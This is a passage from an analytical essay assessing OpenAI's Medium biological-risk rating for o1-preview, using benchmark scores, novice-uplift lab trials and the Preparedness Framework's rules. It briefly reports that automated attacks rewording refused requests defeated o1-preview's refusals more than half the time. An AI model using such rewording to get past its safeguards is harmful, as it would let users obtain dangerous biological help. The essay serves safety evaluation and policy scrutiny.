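| ProtocolQA | 81% (final version) | About 79%, using the internet | No, because the model did about as well as the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | 69% | Not published | Unclear, and 69% might already be an expert's score |
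| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | About 60%, using specialised software | No, because the test may be harder than the real task |

Of the three tests, ProtocolQA was the best candidate for supporting OpenAI's conclusion that the model couldn't help non-experts. Righetti thought the test was somewhat easy compared with real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence for that conclusion, but the model passed.

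For the tacit knowledge test, Righetti could only argue by analogy with other difficult tests. In one well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers, and in another popular benchmark only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If the tacit knowledge questions had similar faults, an expert might not score much above 69% either. He also noted that an average can hide uneven knowledge. A model might know a lot about one threat and very little about another, and a novice would only need help with one.

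Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which o1-preview fell well short of the experts. But FutureHouse wrote those questions to test whether models could assist professional biologists with new research, and experts typically need between ten minutes and an hour for each. A novice might not need to solve such complicated problems, and some threats involve no cloning. Righetti also suspected that a novice could get more out of the model by breaking a problem into parts, or by connecting the model to the software the experts had used. But in a pilot study he cited, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such tools, which had no clear effect on their cloning test results.

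Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he didn't know whether OpenAI could. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for an outsider to check, which other companies had not done.

His reasoning about the tests seems right. He was, if anything, generous to OpenAI in comparing the models with experts, because a beginner can learn plenty from a tutor who knows less than a professor. But he overstated OpenAI's claim when he described it as saying that o1-preview could not give novices "meaningfully improved assistance". OpenAI had claimed only that the models did not enable novices to create biological threats. The three tests don't establish that weaker claim either, for the same reasons.

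OpenAI gave the need for hands-on skill as the reason for its conclusion, and it called two of the three tests an "early indicator" for laboratory studies still to come. It could therefore reply that it never based the conclusion on those scores. But if the conclusion came from a general fact about laboratories, OpenAI would have reached it whatever the scores in the card, even for a model that got every question right.

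### The replies

In the discussion of the essay, the creator of BioLP-Bench, another troubleshooting test, raised a problem for anyone relying on these scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored similarly on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%), but on BioLP-Bench Claude scored 7% and GPT-4o 17%. Two tests of supposedly the same skill should agree more closely. Righetti replied that o1-preview and human experts had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-Bench, which would make sense if BioLP-Bench were harder. The creator accepted this for o1-preview but doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable, since his own were graduate students.

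Another reader thought the worry was overdone, saying that gene cloning is not that hard and that YouTube already covers most of the troubleshooting. The 2025 trials supported half of this argument.

OpenAI came closest to answering Righetti in its December 2024 system card for the full version of o1, which included some of the human scores that Righetti had found missing. The scores confirmed Righetti's suspicion that o1-preview was already at an expert's level on the tacit knowledge test, but on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA every model scored below the median scientist. OpenAI did not revise its reasoning in response to either result, and repeated its September sentence about non-experts word for word.

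### A lower bound

OpenAI cautioned in December that its test results were "a lower bound for potential risks", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model might bring out abilities that the tests had missed.

OpenAI warned that its tests give only a lower bound on what the models can do. If the tests show that a model can help experts, this warning strengthens the finding, because the model's true ability is at least as great as the measured one. But a lower bound can't show that a model is unable to do something. To conclude that o1 does not enable non-experts to create biological threats, OpenAI needed an upper bound, which its tests did not provide.

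In September, METR reported that the o1 models did no better than the best public model in its tests of their ability to work autonomously, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what they could do. OpenAI did not include a similar caveat about how much the models could help non-experts.

Righetti had suggested that developers could allow for the problem by forecasting how much their models would improve as people learned to use them. His example was Anthropic, which had found that Claude 3 crossed none of its warning lines and still put a 30% chance on its crossing at least one within three months. (Righetti first described this as the chance of reaching the danger threshold itself. A reader pointed out that it was only the line at which Anthropic would build harder tests, and he corrected it.)

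The tests could not set an upper bound on how much the models could help non-experts, so OpenAI had to rely on the argument that novices lack hands-on skill. That argument could have been a good one, because better prompting does not enable a chatbot to do physical work. If manual skill is what stops novices, it doesn't matter much how far the tests underestimate the model. The way to find out whether it does stop them is to observe novices doing laboratory work.

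### The Los Alamos pilot

The first public mention of the Los Alamos study's outcome came in July 2025, ten months after o1-preview's release. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter item, says the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The full account, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, followed in December 2025 and is much more modest. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a routine task that takes about three days. Five, chosen at random, had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Each participant had two attempts.

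| Result | ChatGPT o1 and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the right product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The group with ChatGPT was ahead on every measure, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a lead as large as the one on the first attempt about one time in four, and a lead as large as the one for the confirmed product half the time. The researchers said only that the results were consistent with uplift. A specialist also gave some help to participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike.

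Of the published trials, this one comes closest to testing o1-preview, because it used the finished version of the same model. However, the researchers encouraged participants to use a "deep research" mode, which o1-preview's first users did not have. OpenAI gave the researchers access to ChatGPT, and Los Alamos paid for the study.

In early rehearsals, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, on the theory that beginners would rather be shown what to do than read about it. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. OpenAI's hope that a camera would help novices learn was not borne out in that laboratory, though it may be in the future.

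Three of the five people in the internet-only group finished the task, so the researchers concluded that it was too easy to reveal much uplift. The result also bears on OpenAI's argument, because people with no laboratory experience completed a procedure that takes hands-on skill within days. They had all the equipment laid out for them and someone to ask, and the task was far simpler than creating a threat. But a beginner can clearly learn some of what "requires hands-on laboratory skills" in a week.

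The researchers argued that studies of this kind shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and should concentrate on observing how novices use the models. Those observations are valuable, but variation between people is normally a reason to recruit more participants, and another group had done so by the time the account appeared.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

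That group was Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Righetti was one of the two senior authors of its study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 participants and calls it the largest and longest of its kind. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, half of them were studying a biological science, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They were about as close as a trial could get to the person in OpenAI's definition of High, who has taken an introductory course.

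The study had five tasks, which together modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants were told what to achieve but had to work out the method without help from other people. They also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 76 people could use the internet, with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off. GPT-5 was added in August. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

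The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

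(The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large in the models' favour if they made no difference.)

As far as anyone can tell from nine successes, the models did not help people finish the whole sequence. They probably did help with growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split the work into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded in the group with models than in the group without. Using the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that having models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

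The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because the tasks were harder than expected. Active Site had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and says it surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

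The low success rate matters more to OpenAI's conclusion than the comparison between the groups. With four successes in 77, the true rate was probably below 13%, even allowing for chance. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, 156 hours to work in and better models than o1-preview. The tasks were also separate and somewhat simplified, and participants did not have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory. If at most a small minority of students could complete the separate tasks with models as good as o3, it is very unlikely that they could have completed the whole process with o1-preview.

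But eight weeks is not long for someone determined, and the participants were ordinary volunteers paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Someone who was good at getting answers out of models, or who had two years, might do much better. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, though the funders had no authority over the design.

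### Where the novices got stuck

The trial gave less support to OpenAI's reasoning. Growing cells was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize a healthy culture from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which gives some support to the reader who had told Righetti that the troubleshooting was on YouTube.

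Cloning is hard. Few people completed the DNA assembly task, which involves many choices and much planning before any lab work. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though they should have been good at this planning because it is done on a screen. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think that the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

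SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and infer that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, for example by recommending the right DNA fragments where a model from mid-2025 had recommended the wrong ones.

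This affects how long OpenAI's reassurance is likely to hold. A better chatbot would help novices who fail because the chatbot told them to use the wrong fragment, but it wouldn't do much for those who fail because they are clumsy with their hands. Both kinds of failure evidently occurred in 2025, in proportions nobody has measured. More accurate advice might not lead more novices to succeed, since they could get stuck at a later step, and only another trial would show whether they do. But OpenAI named one obstacle and treated it as permanent, when at least part of the real obstacle was a fault in the models that their developers were working to fix.

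o1-preview surely had the same fault in a worse form, given its failures on the cloning questions and at basic DNA design. In September 2024, OpenAI could have pointed to those failures as a reason why the model would not get a novice very far. It would have been a sounder reason than the one it gave, though it would have had to withdraw it later.

### Much larger gains at a computer

Another study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio used models of the same generation and got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of difficult, computer-based biology problems. Some had only the internet. Others could also use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

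The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices with the internet but no models (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was more than 17% with models and about 5% without. Novices with models did better than the internet group on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for instance, they scored 28%, against 5% for novices without models and 22% for experts with the internet.

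Most of the study's comparison depends on ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, who did the written and multiple-choice tests and alternated between working with and without models. Only the other 47, who did the programming and design tasks, were randomly assigned. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may not have been enough to show what they could do. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a difference this large.

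On one set, a virology design task, the novices with models scored slightly lower than those without, 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the published paper the task was based on. They suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model, because a model would have helped mainly by finding the information.

Active Site's trial found no uplift and Scale AI's found a lot, but the two results are fairly consistent. A novice whose score rises from 5% to 17% has improved greatly but still gets five out of six questions wrong. A written test gives credit for each right answer separately, but in a laboratory one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. A large gain in answering hard questions and a very small gain in finishing long procedures is roughly what one should expect from models whose advice is often useful and often wrong.

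Novices also didn't get the full benefit of the models. On many of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who were using it. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory, where people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture. They suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. If they are right, the same model will help an expert more than a novice, which is what OpenAI claimed about o1-preview.

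On one set of short-answer questions, however, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A model's score on its own can therefore overstate or understate what a novice could do with it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute has been testing advanced models since November 2023, and its results sound more alarming than Active Site's. It published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help.

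The finding about written procedures agrees with the Scale AI study that models greatly improve what novices can put on paper. But a fivefold increase is hard to interpret without the starting point, because it could mean going from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. The finding about laboratory tasks is harder to weigh, because novices who succeed with a model might have succeeded without it. In Active Site's trial, four novices with models succeeded at a hard set of laboratory tasks, but so did five without them.

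### Reading the later trials back to September 2024

Nobody has published a trial of novices using o1-preview. The Los Alamos, Active Site and Scale AI studies all used newer models, and their participants could also search the web, which o1-preview could not do when it came out.

The trials used later, stronger models, so novices' failures are much more informative about o1-preview than their successes. The gains in the Scale AI study can't be attributed to o1-preview, which might have produced half of them or almost none. But a model weaker than o3 at biology is unlikely to have helped novices complete laboratory work that they could not complete with o3. Active Site's trial is therefore the best available evidence for OpenAI's statement that o1-preview did not enable non-experts. OpenAI made the statement 17 months before the trial's results appeared.

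The trials provide much less evidence about whether o1-preview gave non-experts smaller but still meaningful help. If stronger models made a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, o1-preview's effect was probably smaller, and a trial would have needed many hundreds of participants to detect it. The effect on written questions may well have been large, since novices seem to have done much better on them even with the older GPT-4o.

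## What the Medium rating required and what OpenAI did

If OpenAI had concluded that o1-preview could help non-experts make a biological threat, it would have had to rate the model High, and its own rules would have barred release until safeguards reduced the risk. At Medium, the rules allowed OpenAI to release the model without new safeguards, so the biological safeguards it added over the following months were voluntary.

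### The three safety baselines

OpenAI set three "safety baselines" in its 2023 framework, on top of the testing and refusals it already used. The baselines cover security, release and further development.

The security baseline is meant to stop someone from stealing a model and running it without its safeguards. If a model reaches High in any category before mitigations, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must have hardened its security by the time the model reaches that level. OpenAI suggested limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments.

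Under the release baseline, OpenAI may release only models rated Medium or below after mitigations. It can still release a model initially rated High if mitigations lower the rating to Medium, and it mentioned restricting access to trusted users as one way to do that. Under the development baseline, OpenAI must bring a model rated Critical down to High before developing it further, although safety work on it may continue.

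| Highest rating before mitigations | Security | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | No added requirement | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Hardened by the time the model reaches High | Only after mitigations bring it down to Medium | Allowed |
| Critical | Hardened | Only after mitigations bring it down to Medium | Only after mitigations bring it down to High |

Low and Medium share a row because the same baselines apply to both. OpenAI ended the framework with two hypothetical cases, one in which a model reaches High for persuasion and another in which a model is forecast to reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months. It gave no example of a model reaching Medium, presumably because that rating would trigger so little.

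Only a forecast of High can trigger the security baseline while a model is still at Medium. In September 2024, OpenAI said that help for experts "may" be a leading indicator, which comes close to such a forecast, but OpenAI did not give a level or a date.

### The same rating before and after mitigations

OpenAI gave the released o1 models the same rating despite their refusals, and its only explanation was caution. The framework better indicates what a lower rating would have required. In it, OpenAI planned to test its safeguarded models under the worst conditions it knew of, to check that the safeguards worked reliably. Such testing matters because a refusal offers little protection if a determined user can get around it.

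In September 2024, a determined user could often get the models to comply with requests they had first refused. OpenAI reported on automated attacks that reworded refused requests to try to get an answer. o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. The figures cover several kinds of harmful request, so the rate for biology alone may have been different. The new models were much better than GPT-4o at resisting known tricks. On one of OpenAI's hardest tests, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 22. But o1-preview still gave in to more than half of the automated attacks, so its refusals were a poor reason to lower its biological rating to Low.

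The versions with and without safety training may also have behaved more alike than their names suggest. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, the pre-mitigation o1-mini scored 1.00 for avoiding unsafe answers about violent crime, and the pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 0.92. When OpenAI (2025) released its next small reasoning model, o3-mini, it described the pre-mitigation version as actively trained to help even when the answer would be unsafe, which it had not said of the o1 versions. The pre-mitigation o1 models evidently answered the long biological questions, since their scores were high, but if they held back on some, the tests understated what o1-preview could do.

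OpenAI gave o1-preview no credit for safeguards, so its rating stayed at Medium, the highest level OpenAI could release. If that rating had been one level too low, the model would have been over the limit. OpenAI acknowledged in December that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk. It could release the model only because it judged the risk to be below High before any safeguards, and that judgement depended on the untested claim about non-experts.

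The caution also did not affect release, because OpenAI could release the models whether it rated them Medium or Low after mitigations. But it could not have released a model that it rated High both before and after mitigations. The equal ratings are therefore weak evidence of how strict the company would be when a strict rating would block a release.

### Persuasion had already made the models Medium

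The biological finding did not change o1-preview's overall level either. GPT-4o was already Medium overall because of persuasion, and the o1 models were about as persuasive. In one test, OpenAI had human raters score replies by people and models to posts from an online forum where users ask others to challenge their views. A reply from the released o1-preview scored higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 82% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. OpenAI judged that the o1 models wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's, though no better than those of top writers, and rated the models Medium for persuasion.

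If OpenAI had found no biological help, it could have released o1-preview on the same day under the same rules. The security and release baselines would both have applied if it had found that the model enabled first-year biology students to create a threat. The release depended on whether the model was rated Medium or High, but most of the biological evidence OpenAI published was about whether it was Low or Medium.

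### What the framework did require

The framework did impose some duties at Medium, but they were procedural. OpenAI wrote that a rise in any one category would trigger its procedural commitments, and the move from Low to Medium for CBRN was such a rise. These were the main duties:

- testing during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled or a major algorithmic advance occurred
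- updating the internal scorecard of risk levels
- putting the case for the new level to the Safety Advisory Group, and then to OpenAI's leadership with possible next steps
- a monthly report on risks to the group, the leadership and the board
- sending the board the relevant documents without waiting for it to ask

Most of these would have applied to o1-preview at any level. For example, a new way of training models to reason was arguably a major algorithmic advance, so OpenAI would have had to test the model again even if it expected another Low rating.

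Outsiders can confirm only part of this, because the monthly reports and the board's papers are internal. OpenAI published the new levels and reported that the advisory group had reviewed the results. It also reported testing throughout training and again just before launch.

OpenAI had also promised independent audits of its scorecard tests, but it left their timing to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The September card describes no audit of the biological tests. That doesn't break the promise, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for the scores. Outside groups tested the models in other areas. METR, for instance, received o1-preview on 3 September to study how well it could work autonomously, and finished on 9 September, three days before the release.

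### The board and the safety institutes

*An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which OpenAI published four days after the release, reports that the board and its Safety and Security Committee both reviewed the safety assessment of o1. The committee looked at the test results and the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether the model was fit to launch. The framework allows the board to review decisions but does not oblige it to, so the review was more than a Medium rating required.

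In the same announcement, OpenAI said the committee would become an independent body of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and the other members would be Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Together with the full board, the committee would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

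o1-preview was already on sale by then. OpenAI was announcing the committee's independence as a change, so the review of o1 presumably took place under the earlier arrangement. OpenAI did not say whether the committee had raised any objections or asked for anything to change. The power to delay is also narrower than the power to reverse a decision, which the framework had already given the board. But a small committee whose whole job is safety is probably more likely to use its power than a full board with a company to run.

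On launch day, OpenAI announced that it had given the US and UK government AI safety institutes early access to a research version of the model. It called this a first step towards a process for testing future models before and after release. It reported no findings and did not say whether either institute had tested the model's biological abilities. The framework included a general promise to keep giving governments and outside researchers access to models of any rating, but it did not commit OpenAI to waiting for their results.

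By December, the two institutes had also tested the full o1 for a limited period before its release, according to NIST, the US standards agency. They covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, compared o1 with o1-preview and other models, and gave OpenAI their findings before release. OpenAI mentioned these tests in its December card but left out the results.

### The safeguards that followed

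In September, OpenAI said only that it had added "commensurate safeguards" for the new models. It was more specific in December, when OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards with a focus on CBRN and persuasion because both had recently risen to Medium. This is the clearest evidence that the rating had any effect. It listed these measures:

- filtering the training data, including the removal of sensitive CBRN material
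- new policies on which CBRN requests to refuse, and further measures applied while the model is in use
- classifiers and monitoring that warn users or block unsafe use
- more effort to detect misuse for CBRN purposes and suspend the users responsible
- more investment in information security and technical security

For persuasion, it also trained the model to refuse some political tasks.

OpenAI gave no dates or budgets for these measures and called them all "preliminary". It is hard to tell how much was new, because OpenAI already had refusals, classifiers and monitoring in September.

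Data filtering could be the most durable of these measures, because a jailbreak can't extract information that a model never learned. But filtering has to happen before or during training, so it could not help with o1-preview, which was already trained. The full o1 did about as well as o1-preview on most of the biological tests, so if OpenAI did remove CBRN material from o1's training data, the removal had little visible effect. Much of what those tests cover may be biology that a model can learn from ordinary scientific papers.

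The evidence about refusals is better. While testing o3-mini, OpenAI had people try to get harmful answers from three models, and about 14% of the conversations concerned bioterrorism. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the requests, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%, though OpenAI noted that some requests did not warrant refusal. The safety-trained o3-mini also reliably refused the long biological questions. These results concern people using OpenAI's products. Refusals would offer no protection if someone stole a model and removed its safety training, which is why the framework treats security separately.

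Of OpenAI's measures, its investment in security went furthest beyond the framework, which required stronger security only for a model at High or forecast to reach it. OpenAI said it wanted to be ready before its models reached High. It had made the same point in 2023, warning that the protections needed at High take time to build.

### Whether the rating was a leading indicator

OpenAI's remark that help for experts "may provide a leading indicator of future developments" is too vague to be wrong. A more useful version would be that a model which helps experts is a sign that later models will soon help novices. The ratings that followed fit this version fairly well:

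| Date | Model | Biological rating | OpenAI's position on non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium | Not enabled, because models cannot replace laboratory skill |
| December 2024 | o1 | Medium | The same |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | Not enabled, because models cannot "yet" replace laboratory skill |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium | Models are close to giving novices meaningful help |
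| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Meaningful help is possible but not established |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning version | Treated as High | The same |

The test results do little to explain why OpenAI added "yet" in January. o3-mini did about as well as earlier models on tacit knowledge, and its scores of 18% and 23% on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions were no improvement on o1. But it reached the expert average on BioLP-Bench, and four of the seven biologists who spent a week with it said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online, compared with two of the six who had used o1-preview. OpenAI may have added the word only because its old sentence made the limitation sound permanent.

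The change in February was much bigger. Deep research is a tool that searches the web at length and writes reports, and OpenAI built it on an early version of its o3 model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) repeats the finding that the model can help experts plan, but drops the statements that it does not enable non-experts and that the risk is limited. OpenAI wrote that several biological tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, which would warrant a High rating, and that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future.

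Deep research had improved on several tests. Without web access, the pre-mitigation version scored above 20% at all five stages of the long questions, including ideation, where o1-preview had done poorly. With web access, it scored 62% on the virology troubleshooting questions, 21 points higher than GPT-4o. But its best score on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions was 28%, below the median scientist's 42%.

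No novices took part in the tests OpenAI cited. In September it had argued that non-experts lacked hands-on laboratory skill, which a model's higher score on a written test doesn't give them. If that argument had been right, these scores could not have put the models close to being able to help novices. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind about the argument as well as the models, though it never said so. It now wrote about "informational barriers" to making a weapon and called for better physical security for dangerous materials. That advice makes most sense if information will soon be easy to get but materials will still be hard to get.

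The February statement also forecast a High rating, which the September remark had not. Under the framework's wording, OpenAI now had to have stronger security in place by the time a model reached that level. OpenAI wrote that it was "intensifying" its investment in safeguards and putting more into security, but it did not mention the baseline.

OpenAI was still not lowering its risk ratings to account for refusals. The released version of deep research scored 0% on the long questions about the four physical stages because it refused them, yet its CBRN rating after mitigations was Medium. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that month, in an update for the Paris AI summit, that it could release only models rated Medium or below after mitigations. It now expected a High model soon, so it would have to start counting safeguards in its ratings, stop releasing its best models, or change the rules.

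OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium ten months before it first treated a model as High for biology, which was useful notice because the company had to build monitoring and improve its security. But GPT-4o had already provided an earlier sign. Its written answers were about as accurate as those of some of the best experts, and OpenAI rated it Low.

The Medium rating predicted OpenAI's later ratings well, but those came from the same company and some of the same written tests. It is less clear that the rating predicted what novices could do in a laboratory. OpenAI applied its High rating to ChatGPT agent only as a precaution. In Active Site's trial that same summer, students with leading models were no more likely than others to complete all the core laboratory tasks.

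### A framework without Medium

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI changed the rules in the second version of its framework, which kept the High and Critical levels and set no threshold below them. OpenAI said that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to release even without safeguards. It expected this to change soon and wanted the new framework to focus on the protections that stronger models would need.

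Neither of o1-preview's Medium ratings has an equivalent in this version of the rules. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, and helping an expert reproduce a known threat meets none of the thresholds. If OpenAI had assessed o1-preview under the new rules and reached the same conclusions, it would have reported only that the model was below High.

The definition of High for biology changed too. A model now reaches it by giving novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents a problem with the 2023 version, which compared models with "existing resources". Those would eventually include other chatbots, so each new model might look only slightly more helpful than the last, and the total increase could become large without any one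 model reaching High.

Other changes made the scale more lenient. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. The 2025 scale counts a novel threat only if it is highly dangerous, and then rates the model Critical. A model that let anyone create a known threat used to be Critical and is now High, which partly addresses thezvi's complaint that the top two levels were too close together.

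OpenAI also stopped requiring a post-mitigation score. It may release a model rated High once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are needed, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Equal ratings before and after mitigation are no longer a problem, because a model can stay High and still be released. The old rule also depended on judgement, but it produced a second published rating that readers could compare with the first.

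Medium gave little warning by the time OpenAI dropped it. By February 2025 the level covered both o1-preview, which OpenAI said could not enable non-experts, and deep research, which it thought was about to help novices. But with no rating below High to show that a model is getting close to that level, readers now depend on OpenAI to tell them in words, as it did with deep research.

### High as a precaution

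OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and to GPT-5's reasoning version in August, without definite evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This reversed the burden of proof it had applied to o1-preview, which it kept below High because it believed the model did not enable non-experts. It treated ChatGPT agent as High because it could no longer rule out that the model would help them.

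OpenAI would have had trouble justifying o1-preview's Medium rating under the later standard. Righetti argued later in 2024 that OpenAI's tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, and nothing OpenAI published in September could rule it out either. OpenAI could fairly reply that precaution should depend on how likely the danger is, and that a weaker model with no web access was less likely to be dangerous. Even so, it would have needed a better reason than the one it gave. Rating a model High as a precaution also had consequences that the equal ratings of 2024 did not, because OpenAI must have stronger security and safeguards against misuse in place before it can release a High model.

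Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the rules again. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its biological tests were still meant to detect the High level, and Astra passed at least two of the four thresholds.
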